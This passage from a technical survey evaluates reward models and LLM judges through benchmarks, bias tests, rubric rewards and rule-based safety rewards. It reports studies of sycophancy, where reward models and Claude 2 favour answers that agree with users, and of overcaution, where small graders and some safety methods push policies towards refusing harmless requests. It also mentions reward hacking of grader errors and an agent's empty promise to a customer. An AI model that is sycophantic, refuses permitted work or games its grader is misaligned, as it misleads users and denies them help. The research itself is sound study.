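| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B (reward model) | 56.6% | 0.95 |

The ensemble disagrees with almost a third of the votes but still ranks the models almost perfectly, because each model appears in about 1,600 comparisons and random mistakes largely cancel out. Suppose one model wins 60% of its votes and another wins 40%, and the ensemble agrees with a random 68.6% of votes regardless of which model won. The first model's win rate according to the ensemble is then $0.6 \times 0.686 + 0.4 \times 0.314 = 53.7\%$, and the second's is 46.3%. The mistakes shrink the gap from 20 points to about 7, but the standard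 error of a win rate over 1,600 comparisons is only about 1.3 points, so the order stays the same. The 20 models were also easier to rank because they ranged from GPT-4o to much weaker models with 7 billion parameters.

The last two rows of the table show that agreement with votes is a poor guide to how well a method ranks models. Always choosing the longer answer matches more votes than the Skywork reward model does, but it ranks the models badly because its mistakes consistently favour the wordiest models.

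How good a score of 68.6% is depends on how often voters agree with each other, which PPE can't be used to measure because it has only one vote per pair. If a typical voter sides with the majority 80% of the time, a score of 68.6% means that the ensemble picks the majority's answer in about 81% of pairs. If a typical voter does so only 70% of the time, the same score means that the ensemble picks the majority's answer in about 96% of pairs.

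A second part of PPE avoids noisy votes by using questions with checkable answers. It contains 2,555 prompts, each with 32 answers from the same model, and a program determines which answers are correct. Frick and colleagues assume that an expert would always prefer a correct answer to an incorrect one. Given one of each, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the correct answer in 86% of the mathematics pairs but only 63% of the pairs on difficult science questions, 58% on following instructions and 54% on code. Its average was 68%, and the best reward model's was 69%. Noisy labels are a much less plausible explanation for these errors. The pairs also resemble those used in training more closely than the Arena pairs do, because both answers come from one model.

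### RewardBench 2

RewardBench 2, which Malik and colleagues released in June 2025, also fixes in advance which answer is right. It has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them previously unreleased questions people had asked a chatbot. In five of the six domains, the reward scores one right answer and three wrong ones and passes if the right answer gets the highest score, so random guessing would pass 25% of the time. The table shows how the wrong answers differ from the right one and gives the scores of the leading reward model and two LLM judges from 2025.

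| Domain (prompts) | What is wrong with the wrong answers | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality (475) | They contain false statements | 84.6 | 75.5 | 82.7 |
| Precise instruction following (160) | They break a rule such as "Answer without the letter u" | 66.3 | 61.9 | 41.9 |
| Mathematics (183) | They reach the wrong result | 77.6 | 89.8 | 74.9 |
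| Safety (450) | They comply when the model should refuse | 96.7 | 88.1 | 89.5 |
| Focus (495) | They answer a slightly different prompt | 98.4 | 80.5 | 86.2 |
| Ties (102) | They are incorrect, while several others are correct | 81.2 | 81.1 | 83.7 |
| Average | | 84.1 | 79.5 | 76.5 |

Precise instruction following is by far the weakest domain for all three. If a judge either recognises the right answer or guesses, Claude Opus 4's score of 41.9% means it recognised the right answer for only about 23% of the prompts. The wrong answers may be well written and on topic, so the only way to reject them is to check whether they follow the rule in the prompt, sometimes letter by letter. Programs do this reliably, and Malik and colleagues used them to label these answers. A developer who cares about such rules should also check them with programs during training and leave the reward model to judge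 the rest.

The Ties domain tests whether a reward gives similar scores to equally good answers. "Name a color of the rainbow" has seven correct answers. The reward should score all of them above every incorrect answer, and the gap between the two groups should be larger than the spread among the correct answers. If "red" scores 2.0, "green" 1.0 and "brown" 0.8, the order is right, but training would push the policy toward "red" far more strongly than away from "brown".

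RewardBench 2 measures agreement with people only indirectly. For factuality, two language models labelled the answers, and the researchers kept those on which both agreed and spot-checked some of them. An LLM judge that makes the same mistakes as those models is scored as correct when it repeats them. People checked every example in the mathematics and safety domains, but they applied a definition of a right answer rather than choosing the answer they preferred.

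The same Skywork model still ranked first on the public leaderboard when Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested it for biases in *One Bias After Another*. The top five models were within about 5 points of each other overall but differed by more than that in some individual domains, so a developer learns more from the domain scores than from the ranking.

### Length

People often like longer answers. Always choosing the longer answer matches 59.8% of the Arena votes, so a reward that never favoured length would conflict with those votes. A reward has a length bias if it favours long or short answers more than people want, or if it lets length outweigh correctness.

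PPE includes a test on the pairs in which the shorter answer won, where the ensemble's accuracy falls from 68.6% to 55.3%. Length bias may not explain the whole drop, because even a reward that always picked the majority's answer would do worse on these pairs. If voters side with the majority 80% of the time and choose the longer answer in 60% of pairs, a third of the votes for a shorter answer go against the majority. Such a reward would then score 80% overall and 67% on these pairs, about the same drop as the ensemble's. One reward model, Starling-RM-34B, scores only 39.2% on these pairs, which is hard to explain without a real bias towards long answers.

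Fein and colleagues isolated the effect of length by holding correctness fixed. For grade-school mathematics questions, they generated a correct answer of about 171 words, an incorrect one of about 184 words and a verbose version of the correct answer with about 477 words. An unbiased reward model should prefer the correct answer to the incorrect one equally often whether the correct answer is concise or verbose. All five reward models failed this test. The oldest, based on a small language model called DeBERTa, favoured the verbose version. Several newer models often ranked a short wrong answer above a long correct one, apparently because their developers had overcorrected for the earlier bias.

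The correction in the study works inside the reward model. Before producing a score, the model represents the text as a long list of numbers, $h$. Fein and colleagues averaged $h$ over verbose correct answers and over concise ones, took the difference between the averages and scaled it to length 1. This gives a direction $p$ that roughly encodes verbosity. They then removed that component and let the model compute its reward from what remained:

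$$h_{\text{new}} = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

This narrowed the gap between the two versions without retraining the reward model. On RewardBench 2, the correlation between the DeBERTa model's rewards and answer length fell from 0.61 to 0.07. For the leading Skywork model, it rose slightly, from 0.27 to 0.31, as expected if that model had been penalising length.

The correction brought little practical gain. It raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8% when the rewards were used to choose the best of 64 answers to mathematics questions, but lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 70.1% to 69.3%. Fein and colleagues consider this loss acceptable because it is reliably smaller than 5 points. That standard is lenient, since the top five models on the leaderboard are within 5 points of each other. The correction is most useful for a reward with a strong, known bias. Developers should check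 the direction of the bias first, because a penalty on long answers would make most of the newer models worse.

### Style

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of how style can outweigh content. One reward model scored three explanations of Schrödinger's cat. The correct one, which mentions quantum superposition, received 4.48. A version that wrongly says "entanglement" received 4.47, and the same wrong version with an extra clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics received 4.66. If these answers formed a GRPO group, their advantages would be −0.65, −0.76 and +1.41, so training would reinforce the longer wrong answer and discourage the correct one.

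RM-Bench tests this on about 1,300 prompts covering chat, code, mathematics and safety. GPT-4o wrote most of the right and wrong answers, so a reward cannot score well just by favouring a stronger model's answers. Each answer comes in three styles: short, detailed plain text, and detailed text with formatting such as headings and lists. Comparing every style of the right answer with every style of the wrong one gives nine comparisons per prompt. The table shows accuracy in percent.

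| Reward model | Right answer more elaborate | Same style | Wrong answer more elaborate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 |

The first model had the highest average of the nearly 40 that Liu and colleagues tested, but it did worse than guessing when the wrong answer had the more elaborate style. Its accuracy in those cases was about 30% on mathematics and code. SOLAR, a chat model whose own probabilities served as the reward, had the opposite bias and did best when the right answer was the plainer one.

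Judging by the middle column, rewriting both answers in the same style before scoring them would turn the hardest comparisons into ordinary ones, on which the top model was right three times out of four. But rewriting requires an extra model call per answer, can introduce errors, and would remove formatting that people may want. These results are from October 2024, and newer reward models overcorrect for length, which is a reason to repeat the test on any current model.

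### Position

An LLM judge that compares two answers may favour whichever comes first. Developers can test for this by judging each pair in both orders and counting how often the verdict changes. Randomising the order turns the bias into noise. Judging each pair in both orders and keeping only consistent verdicts removes most of the bias, but it doubles the number of judgements and leaves some pairs without a winner. This is usually worthwhile for training, because a tie does less harm than an arbitrary preference.

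Position within the text can affect a reward model even when it scores each answer separately. Fein and colleagues moved the correct option in multiple-choice questions from A to D and, in another test, from the beginning to the end of a list in running text. All five reward models showed a significant position bias, with deviations of 2% to 28% between positions. The DeBERTa model strongly favoured the last option. Removing a position direction, in the same way as for length, substantially reduced the variation for three of the models.

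### Preference for a familiar model's text

A judge may also favour text from its own model family. A high win rate for that family doesn't prove this, since the family may write better answers. To test for this bias, Stahl, Ziegenbein and Wachsmuth (2026), in *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning*, took the win rate each judge gave its own family and subtracted the average win rate that judges from other families gave that same family.

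The result was +3.8 percentage points for a judge from Google's Gemma family, +2.6 for one from Meta's Llama family and −2.8 for one from Alibaba's Qwen family. The largest deviation in the data came from a judge scoring another family's outputs. The Gemma judge gave the Llama outputs a win rate 5.1 points lower than the other judges did. A majority vote of the three judges reduces such deviations, and it agreed with people slightly better than any single judge did, with a correlation of 0.38 for overall quality against 0.34 to 0.36. But neither the test nor the vote can detect a preference that all three judges share, such as one for text that sounds like a language model.

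Fein and colleagues scored 4,800 answers with reward models and correlated the rewards with how much more probable each answer was under one language model than it typically was under nine others. The average correlation was weak, about 0.1 in absolute value, but it reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual language models. They describe this as contamination by writing style, and found that removing a single direction does not fix it. Some of the correlation may be legitimate, because the test does not hold quality fixed and text typical of a stronger model may be better. A developer can check by asking people to compare answers with the same content but very different rewards.

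### A small validation in practice

Most developers do not have 16,000 votes to validate a reward against. Stahl and colleagues show one way to validate a reward on a modest budget. They used GRPO to train a policy to give writers feedback on short stories, with the average of three small models' scores as the reward. One model scored whether the feedback addressed the story's biggest problem (priority), another whether it was specific to the story (specificity), and the third whether following it would improve the story (actionability). The three models were trained on 1,920 pieces of feedback that people had rated in an earlier study.

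To check the reward on new material, the researchers hired five native English speakers with writing or editing experience. Each rated the same 600 pieces of feedback on the three criteria and on overall constructiveness, using a five-point scale. The feedback came from an untrained model, two versions of the trained policy and Gemini 2.5 Flash, so half of it came from policies trained with the reward. The table gives Pearson correlations with human ratings.

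| Criterion | Reward, on labels from the earlier study | Reward, on the new ratings | Three-judge vote, on the new ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| Specificity | 0.87 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| Actionability | 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Constructiveness (full reward) | not measured | 0.43 | 0.38 |

All three correlations are much lower on the new ratings. Different raters and different outputs both contribute, and a narrow range of scores probably also lowers the specificity correlation, since feedback from the three Gemma-based systems averaged more than 4.8 out of 5. A developer who had tested the reward only on the earlier labels would have greatly overestimated its agreement with human raters on the outputs that mattered.

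The raters also disagreed considerably, with a Krippendorff's alpha (a chance-corrected measure of agreement, like kappa) of 0.31. If that is roughly the reliability of one person's rating, the average of five ratings has a reliability of 0.69, and the highest correlation an automated score could reach with it is about 0.83. A correlation of 0.43 with that average then corresponds to 0.52 with the true average opinion. If the 0.43 refers to individual ratings, the highest possible correlation is only 0.56 and the corrected correlation is 0.77. The 0.43 could therefore be moderate or quite good depending on how many ratings went into each human score, so any report of such a correlation needs to state that number.

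Stahl and colleagues take the comparison with the judges as support for using small trained models as the reward. On overall constructiveness, the difference between 0.43 and 0.38 could easily be chance in a sample of 600. The gap on actionability is too large for that, but the judges only picked the better of two pieces of feedback overall, while the reward scored each criterion separately. A fairer test would ask the judges about actionability directly. The small models are clearly cheaper, which matters when a training run needs many thousands of scores.

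The correlations also pool feedback from four systems on different stories. GRPO in this study compared eight pieces of feedback from one policy on one story, so the reward's accuracy within such a group could be higher or lower than 0.43 suggests. Having raters score several samples from the trained policy for each of, say, 75 stories would have measured that accuracy without requiring more ratings.

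The full reward agreed with human ratings of constructiveness better than the actionability score alone did, at 0.43 against 0.30. Yet people gave the policy trained on actionability alone an average constructiveness rating of 4.01, compared with 3.69 for the policy trained on the full reward and 3.55 for the untrained model. One plausible reason is that including specificity helped the full reward distinguish weak systems from strong ones, but specificity was already close to its maximum, so the policy had little room to improve on it.

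### Whether judges are good enough for training

There is a reasonable case that these judges are accurate enough for training. Individual human votes are noisy, so an ensemble that matches 68.6% of them may agree with the majority much more often. Random mistakes also do limited damage. If a judge wrongly favours a long answer to one prompt and a short answer to the next, the two updates don't consistently push the policy towards either length, and over thousands of prompts the real differences in quality dominate. On this view, if a judge ranks 20 models almost perfectly, its mistakes must mostly cancel out.

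A reward model can rank models much as people do but still disagree with many individual votes, and those mistakes can affect training. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B's ranking had a correlation of 0.95 with the human ranking, but it matched only 56.6% of votes. When Frick and colleagues trained models with nine of the reward models, accuracy on individual votes predicted the results far better than rank correlation did.

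Not all mistakes cancel out. Two judges with 70% accuracy can have very different effects on training if one makes scattered errors and the other mostly errs in favour of longer answers.

The evidence supports using a good judge to compare finished models that differ clearly in quality. Developers training a model should also look at the on-policy pairs that the reward gets wrong. If the wrongly preferred answers are mostly longer, more heavily formatted or closer to one model's style, the policy will probably learn that feature, even if the reward's overall accuracy is high.

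## Written rules, checklists and rubrics as rewards for conversation

A reward model learns from examples, so it can end up scoring long or heavily formatted answers higher without anyone choosing that. Developers can instead list what a good reply should do and reward the policy for each item it satisfies. Other people can then read the criteria and object to them. But the score agrees with human judgement only if the list is complete, the items are weighted sensibly and the grader applies each one correctly.

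### Hand-built rewards for early chatbots

In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019), Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues put more than 40 small chatbots on a website, recorded 14,232 exchanges with users and trained new chatbots on the recordings. Their reward was a weighted sum of seven signals, most taken from the user's reaction. They also trained a separate chatbot on each signal alone and asked people to rate each of these chatbots on five seven-point scales, for a total between 5 and 35. The last column of the table shows which signals the team kept in a follow-up a year later.

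| Signal | Weight | Rating when used alone | Kept in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question words and question marks in the chatbot's reply | 0.157 | 14.7 | Yes |
| Number of times the user typed "ha" | 0.153 | 13.0 | Yes |
| Number of words in the user's reply | 0.148 | 13.7 | No |
| Positive sentiment in the user's reply | 0.142 | 15.4 | Yes |
| Sentiment that improves during the conversation | 0.142 | 13.6 | No |
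| Similarity in meaning between the user's message and the reply | 0.138 | 12.4 | Yes |
| Length of the conversation | 0.120 | 13.6 | No |

The weights are almost equal and don't correspond closely to the ratings. Laughter has the second-highest weight, but the chatbot trained on it had the second-lowest rating. The ratings have margins of error of about 1.5 to 1.8 points, so only the larger differences are informative.

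Users could also vote individual replies up or down. In the follow-up, *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning*, Jaques, Shen and colleagues (2020) compared 30 signals across replies with positive, negative and neutral votes. Upvoted replies tended to draw more laughter and positive sentiment from the user, to resemble the user's message more closely and to contain less repetition. Conversation length was no greater for upvoted replies. The new reward weighted two similarity measures and two repetition measures at 0.15 each, and the user's sentiment, the user's laughter, the chatbot's sentiment and the chatbot's questions at 0.10 each.

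Both rewards changed the chatbots' behaviour in ways that nobody had specified. After the 2019 training, the team noticed that the chatbots had become more polite and cheerful, using phrases such as "I'm sorry", "you're not alone" and "glad", presumably because these had drawn positive reactions in the recordings. A chatbot trained without a KL penalty went further, asking a question in every turn and padding each reply to the maximum length.

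The 2020 chatbots drew more of the positive reactions that the reward measured, but people liked them less than the original model. The original model scored 16.0 in total, and the best chatbot trained on the combined reward scored 12.2. Raters found the trained chatbots much less varied, even though 30% of the reward's weight was meant to discourage repetition. Jaques and colleagues suspect that the small set of recordings led the chatbots to settle on a narrow range of successful replies, and they also doubt that their signals cover everything that makes a conversation good.

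In *Ensemble-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning for Chatbots*, Cuayáhuitl, Lee and colleagues (2019) trained a chatbot without choosing reward signals by hand. The chatbot picked each reply from 20 candidates. It earned +1 for the reply a person had given at that point in a recorded conversation and −1 for a reply taken at random from elsewhere. Fifteen judges then rated 500 dialogues for fluency, engagingness and consistency, and the rewards correlated with their average ratings at 0.90 to 0.91.

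That correlation is very high, but the dialogues ranged from entirely human replies to entirely random ones, which almost any sensible score could tell apart. The reward also counts a good reply as a mistake if it differs from the one the person gave. The correlation is therefore better evidence that the reward detects incoherence than that it could pick the better of two coherent replies.

### OpenAI's Rule-Based Rewards

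*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI turned a written safety policy into a reward. OpenAI did this partly because human labellers filled gaps in their instructions with their own assumptions. When ranking replies to users who mentioned self-harm, for instance, some favoured replies that gave a US hotline number, which would not have helped people elsewhere.

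The policy assigns each kind of request one of three responses: comply, refuse briefly or, in sensitive cases such as self-harm, refuse with empathy. The researchers broke the descriptions of these responses into *propositions*, yes-or-no statements about a reply such as "contains a short apology" or "contains judgmental language". Rules then rank combinations of propositions. If the model should refuse, a plain refusal is ideal, a judgmental refusal is less good and compliance is unacceptable.

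During training, a language model grades each proposition separately. The probability it gives to "yes" becomes a feature $\phi_i$, and each response type has between 18 and 23 features. The total reward adds a weighted sum of these features to the score $R_{\text{rm}}$ of an ordinary reward model trained only on helpfulness:

$$R_{\text{tot}} = R_{\text{rm}} + \sum_i w_i \phi_i$$

The researchers did not choose the weights by hand. They generated four replies of known rank for each of about 6,700 prompts and looked for weights that put the replies in the right order. For every pair, the fitting procedure minimises

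$$\max(0,\; 1 + R_{\text{tot}}(\text{worse reply}) - R_{\text{tot}}(\text{better reply})),$$

which is zero once the better reply leads by at least 1. The table shows a simplified, hypothetical case in which the model should refuse. The weights are 1 for refusing, −1.1 for judgemental language and −2.5 for complying.

| Reply | Helpfulness score | Refuses | Judgemental | Complies | Total reward |
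|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain refusal | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Judgemental refusal | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Compliance | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 |

The helpfulness model alone ranks the replies in reverse order. With the fitted weights, the order is right and each reply scores 1 higher than the next, so the loss is zero. Fitting takes a few minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts per category are enough. But the weights can only reproduce the ranking in the written policy, so they cannot correct a policy that people would disagree with.

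To check the grader, the researchers labelled the propositions for 518 replies themselves. The smallest grader was right 44% of the time, two intermediate ones 68% and 75%, and the largest 94%. The last figure may be slightly high, because the researchers tuned the grader's instructions on the same replies. Policies trained with larger graders refused fewer harmless requests and were about as safe. The small graders' mistakes therefore pushed the policy towards refusing rather than cancelling out.

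Members of the research team then judged replies from three policies without knowing which was which. The policy trained with rules avoided disallowed content in 97.3% of cases and answered 97.0% of the requests it should have answered. On the same two measures, a policy trained on human safety labels scored 100% and 84.7%, and one trained only for helpfulness scored 93.6% and 98.1%.

This comparison is somewhat unfair to human labels. The labelled data initially contained too few examples of bad refusals, and the first model trained on it refused every harmless request in the test. The researchers repaired the data, but the final model still refused too often. The judges also knew the safety policy extremely well, so their verdicts measure agreement with OpenAI's rules rather than with users' wishes.

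### Choosing rules for each pair of answers

Most rules on a long list are irrelevant to any given request. Li, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models*, started with 100 safety rules generated by GPT-4 and picked five for each pair of answers. Llama3-70B first scored both answers from 0 to 1 on every rule. If $\psi_i(y)$ is the score of answer $y$ on rule $u_i$, the method keeps the five rules with the highest values of

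$$|\psi_i(y_A) - \psi_i(y_B)| + \gamma \, \text{sim}(x, u_i),$$

where the second term is a bonus for rules that resemble the prompt $x$ in meaning. A smaller model then learned to predict the five rules directly, which saves scoring every new pair on all 100. The answer with the higher average score on the five rules counts as the preferred one, and a reward model learns from these labels.

A rule cannot help to choose between two answers that follow it equally well. Li and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the rules with the largest gaps between the two answers' scores carry the most information about the true preference. This can hold only if a rule is more likely to identify the right answer when the gap is larger. In practice, a large gap can also come from a grading error, and a method that selects rules with large gaps will include those errors.

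The resulting reward model scored 95.1% on the safety questions in RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, up from 92.7% before this training. Averaging all 100 rules gave 93.9%, and using five random rules gave 93.3%. The reported percentages imply that, after training, the reward model got about 26 more right of the 490 pairs in which an assistant should refuse or avoid harm, but about 8 fewer of the 250 in which it should answer. Much of the gain therefore came with a stronger preference for refusing. Li and colleagues also suggest that their method could produce better labels than people do, but they tested this on the same benchmark and did not ask people to judge the disputed pairs.

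### Rubrics written for a single prompt

Safety rules apply to many prompts, whereas a medical question may need its own criteria. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a language model write a rubric for each of about 40,000 medical and scientific questions, usually from a reference answer. Their basic reward is the weighted sum given earlier divided by the total weight, where each criterion scores 1 if met and 0 if missed. The weights are 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a known pitfall.

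One of their questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man with severe acidosis should receive in the first four hours. The standard formula gives a total deficit of 780 mEq (milliequivalents, a unit of dose), but the reference answer recommends only about 150 mEq at first, because rapid overcorrection is dangerous. The table applies their rubric, in shortened form, to three hypothetical answers:

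- **Overdose.** The answer explains everything correctly, including the need for caution, but recommends 500 mEq.
- **Brief answer.** It recommends 150 mEq as a partial correction and warns against overcorrection, without showing the calculation.
- **Unsafe follow-up.** It meets every criterion but then adds that the patient should receive the remaining 630 mEq in the fifth hour, without a new blood test.

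| Criterion | Weight | Overdose | Brief answer | Unsafe follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the right formula | 1.0 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 1.0 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Explains why the first correction is partial | 0.7 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Shows the calculation step by step | 0.7 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Uses the patient's data accurately | 0.7 | Yes | No | Yes |
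| Interprets the base deficit | 0.3 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Mentions the risk of overcorrection | 0.9 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Reward** | | **0.81** | **0.49** | **1.00** |

A physician would presumably reject both the overdose and the unsafe follow-up, yet both score far above the brief answer, which is the only safe one. The overdose scores higher because the dose counts for less than a fifth of the total, even though it matters more than all the explanations together. The developer could raise the weight of the dose above 2.7, which would put the brief answer ahead of the overdose, or give no reward unless the dose is correct. Neither change would affect the score of the unsafe follow-up, because the rubric doesn't cover what happens after four hours.

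Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for one overall score from 1 to 10. This produced better policies than the fixed sum, perhaps because a judge can let one dangerous error outweigh several good explanations. But a developer can no longer trace the score to individual criteria.

### Agreement between rubric scores and people

A rubric can make an automated reward agree with people more often. *From Relevance to Utility* (2026) tested a reward for Yuanbao Search on 2,000 pairs of search-result sets. The reward agreed with human verdicts on 68.7% of the pairs without a rubric and on 79.3% with one. About half of the remaining disagreements involved results that partly satisfied the request, and a fifth involved requests so unclear that neither set was better. People choosing between conversational answers may weigh other things, such as tone, so these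 figures can't be assumed to hold for conversation.

*Open Rubric System* (2026) tests a rubric-based judge on data closer to conversation. On the Chinese-language part of PPE, the benchmark based on Chatbot Arena votes, the judge was right on 82.3% of pairs, against 79.6% for the strongest open reward model. But that judge ran on a 235-billion-parameter model. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the system averaged 82.6% over four benchmarks, below the 84.3% of the best reward model of that size. Part of the advantage therefore comes from the larger model rather than the rubrics.

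Gunjal and colleagues found that rubrics helped judge models of every size recognise the better of two medical answers, and helped small models most. In each pair, though, a practitioner had approved one answer, and the other was a deliberately altered version of it. A rubric that lists what a good answer contains is well suited to spotting such alterations, but it may help less in comparing two different answers that a policy wrote.

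Their questions came partly from HealthBench, a 2025 benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations, for which clinicians wrote about 48,000 criteria. A language model applies the criteria, so its verdicts need checking. The natural check is to have physicians apply the same criteria to the same answers, then compare how often the grader agrees with physicians to how often physicians agree with each other. Physicians disagree on this material, which is the subject of *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026). A grader that agrees with physicians as often as they agree with each other could therefore still be well below the human ceiling.

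Automated graders agree closely with people when the criteria are clear and the answers differ greatly. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), people and an LLM judge scored 2,830 pairs of answers using rubrics based on individual users' preferences. They favoured the same answer in 97.5% of pairs and opposite answers in nine pairs. People gave the better answers an average of 0.97 out of 1 and the worse ones 0.12, so the choice was rarely difficult. The judge gave the worse answers an average of 0.39, which would matter to a developer who sets a pass mark for the scores.

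Writing the criteria seems to be harder than applying them. *Rubricon* (2026) compared several ways of generating rubrics automatically, and the best had an average correlation of only 0.43 with human-written rubrics across four benchmarks. In *RUBAS* (2026), which concerns agent safety, human revision generally made rubrics stricter, mainly by tightening criteria that were too permissive or vague. Rubrics from GPT-5.1 differed from the revised version by 0.115 on average, about as much as they differed from one another across five runs. However, leniency is a systematic error, unlike much of the variation between runs.

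### Finding the source of a disagreement

When a rubric scores one answer higher but a person prefers another, the rubric may lack a criterion, its weights may be wrong, or the grader may have misapplied it. Each problem has a different fix, so a developer needs to know which is most common. The developer can find out only if the grader marks each criterion separately, as in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), instead of giving one overall verdict.

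The developer can take a few hundred pairs of answers from the current policy, ask people which answer they prefer and, separately, have people mark every criterion for both answers. Three calculations then divide up the disagreement:

1. Replace the grader's marks with the human marks and recompute the scores. Any increase in agreement is due to **grader error**.
2. Keep the human marks and fit new weights on half of the pairs, as OpenAI did with its propositions. Any further increase on the other half is due to **wrong weights**.
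3. Compare the result with the human ceiling. What remains is mostly due to **missing criteria**, although a score that can only add up separate marks may also be too simple.

Suppose a rubric agrees with 70% of human choices. Agreement rises to 77% when humans mark the criteria instead of the automated grader, and to 79% when the weights are also refitted. The human ceiling is 88%. Grader error then accounts for 7 points, the weights for 2 and missing criteria for up to 9. If every prompt has its own criteria, there is too little data to fit a weight for each criterion, but the developer can fit one for each category, such as essential or optional.

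A developer can check some pairs of answers without fitting any weights. If people reject an answer that meets every criterion their preferred answer meets, no set of positive weights can put the preferred answer ahead. If the human marks are right, the rubric must be missing something. The unsafe follow-up is one such case because it meets all seven criteria. The developer should ask the raters why they rejected it and turn their reasons into new criteria.

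Published tests suggest checking a rubric's criteria before its weights. In *From Relevance to Utility*, removing the negative criteria lowered agreement by 6.5 points and removing the detailed sub-criteria lowered it by 5.0, but weighting all criteria equally lowered it by only 0.3, which could be chance. Gunjal and colleagues found that policies trained without importance labels scored no worse on HealthBench. Unlike the first study, theirs found no benefit from negative criteria, possibly because the language model that wrote the criteria could not predict the policy's mistakes. However, GPT-4o mini graded the answers both in training and in the final test, so a policy that had learned to exploit its grading errors would also have scored well.

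When the grader is a small model, grader error is the first thing to suspect, because accuracy varied so much with size at OpenAI. Clearer instructions can also help. In *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), explicit scoring guidelines brought an LLM grader's marks significantly closer to human annotators' marks.

Average agreement can also hide rare but serious mistakes. Weighting all criteria equally may work for most prompts and still give 0.81 to an answer that recommends a dangerous dose, so developers should separately check highly rewarded answers that fail an essential criterion. They also need to repeat the whole check during training, because the policy may learn to satisfy the written criteria without giving better answers.

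## Honesty and the answers people approve of

A reward can match human approval closely and still favour false answers, because people approve of many false answers without noticing they are false. Mei Davis, the τ-bench customer, could not have known that the promise was empty. Asking more customers would not help, since none of them can see the shop's database. To measure honesty, a developer needs labels from people or programs that can check the facts.

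### Four properties and the labels that test them

Honesty covers several properties, and each needs a different label.

| Property | Meaning | Label that can test it |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Statements about the world are correct | A known answer, or the verdict of someone with sources and time to check |
| Calibration | Stated confidence matches how often the model is right | Right-or-wrong labels on many answers, grouped by stated confidence |
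| Absence of sycophancy | The substance of an answer does not shift towards what the user believes or wants to hear | A comparison of answers to the same question with and without the user's opinion |
| Honesty about its own work | The model's account of what it did is accurate | The log of its actions, or a rerun of the tests it claims to have passed |

On its own, neither a preference vote nor a right-or-wrong label shows whether the model could have known better, which matters for honesty. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) used questions on which ChatGPT and GPT-4 often gave a wrong answer and then defended it with a false claim. When the researchers asked about these claims separately, ChatGPT identified 67% of its own mistakes and GPT-4 identified 87%. Many of the errors therefore did not come from missing knowledge.

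Sycophancy is hard to define and measure. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, found five main ways of measuring it in the literature, but no research on whether people perceive models' answers as sycophantic. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, studied three proposed kinds of sycophancy in 948 situations involving social pressure. A classifier given only the answers identified the right kind 57.8% of the time, although the model's internal activity separated all three perfectly. A single sycophancy score may therefore combine several behaviours, and a reward based only on the text may not reliably distinguish them.

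### Sycophancy in preference data and reward models

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues examined whether human preference data favours answers that agree with the user. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or better matched the user's beliefs. They predicted the human choices with the Bradley–Terry formula, replacing the difference between the two answers' scores with a weighted sum of features, $\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i$. Here $\phi_i$ is 1 if answer A shows more of feature $i$, −1 if B does and 0 if they are equal, and $\alpha_i$ is the feature's weight. This model predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

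Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer won, but truthfulness also helped. No single feature changed the probability of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, so an answer that corrected the user started at a small disadvantage.

Sharma and colleagues next tested the reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a sycophantic answer above a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. That figure overstates the problem, because the sycophantic answers were the best of 4,096 samples and may have scored higher because they were more detailed. When the correction explained why the user was wrong, it usually scored higher, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still outscored it 45% of the time. Crowd workers without internet access also became less reliable at choosing the truthful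 answer as the misconceptions got harder, so collecting more votes from similar workers would not have fixed the reward model.

In a best-of-N test, the researchers instructed a model to be sycophantic, sampled 4,096 answers per misconception and used the reward model to select one. For the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the selected answers were sycophantic. An ideal reward that always ranked truthful answers higher would have reduced this to about 25%. So for roughly half of these misconceptions, the samples included a truthful answer but the reward model selected a sycophantic one.

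The reward's effect on sycophancy in ordinary training was mixed. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more likely to give warmer feedback on work the user liked and to repeat the user's mistakes. But best-of-N sampling with the same reward model, applied to a model without sycophantic instructions, reduced the repetition of mistakes. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning, so the reward cannot have been its only source.

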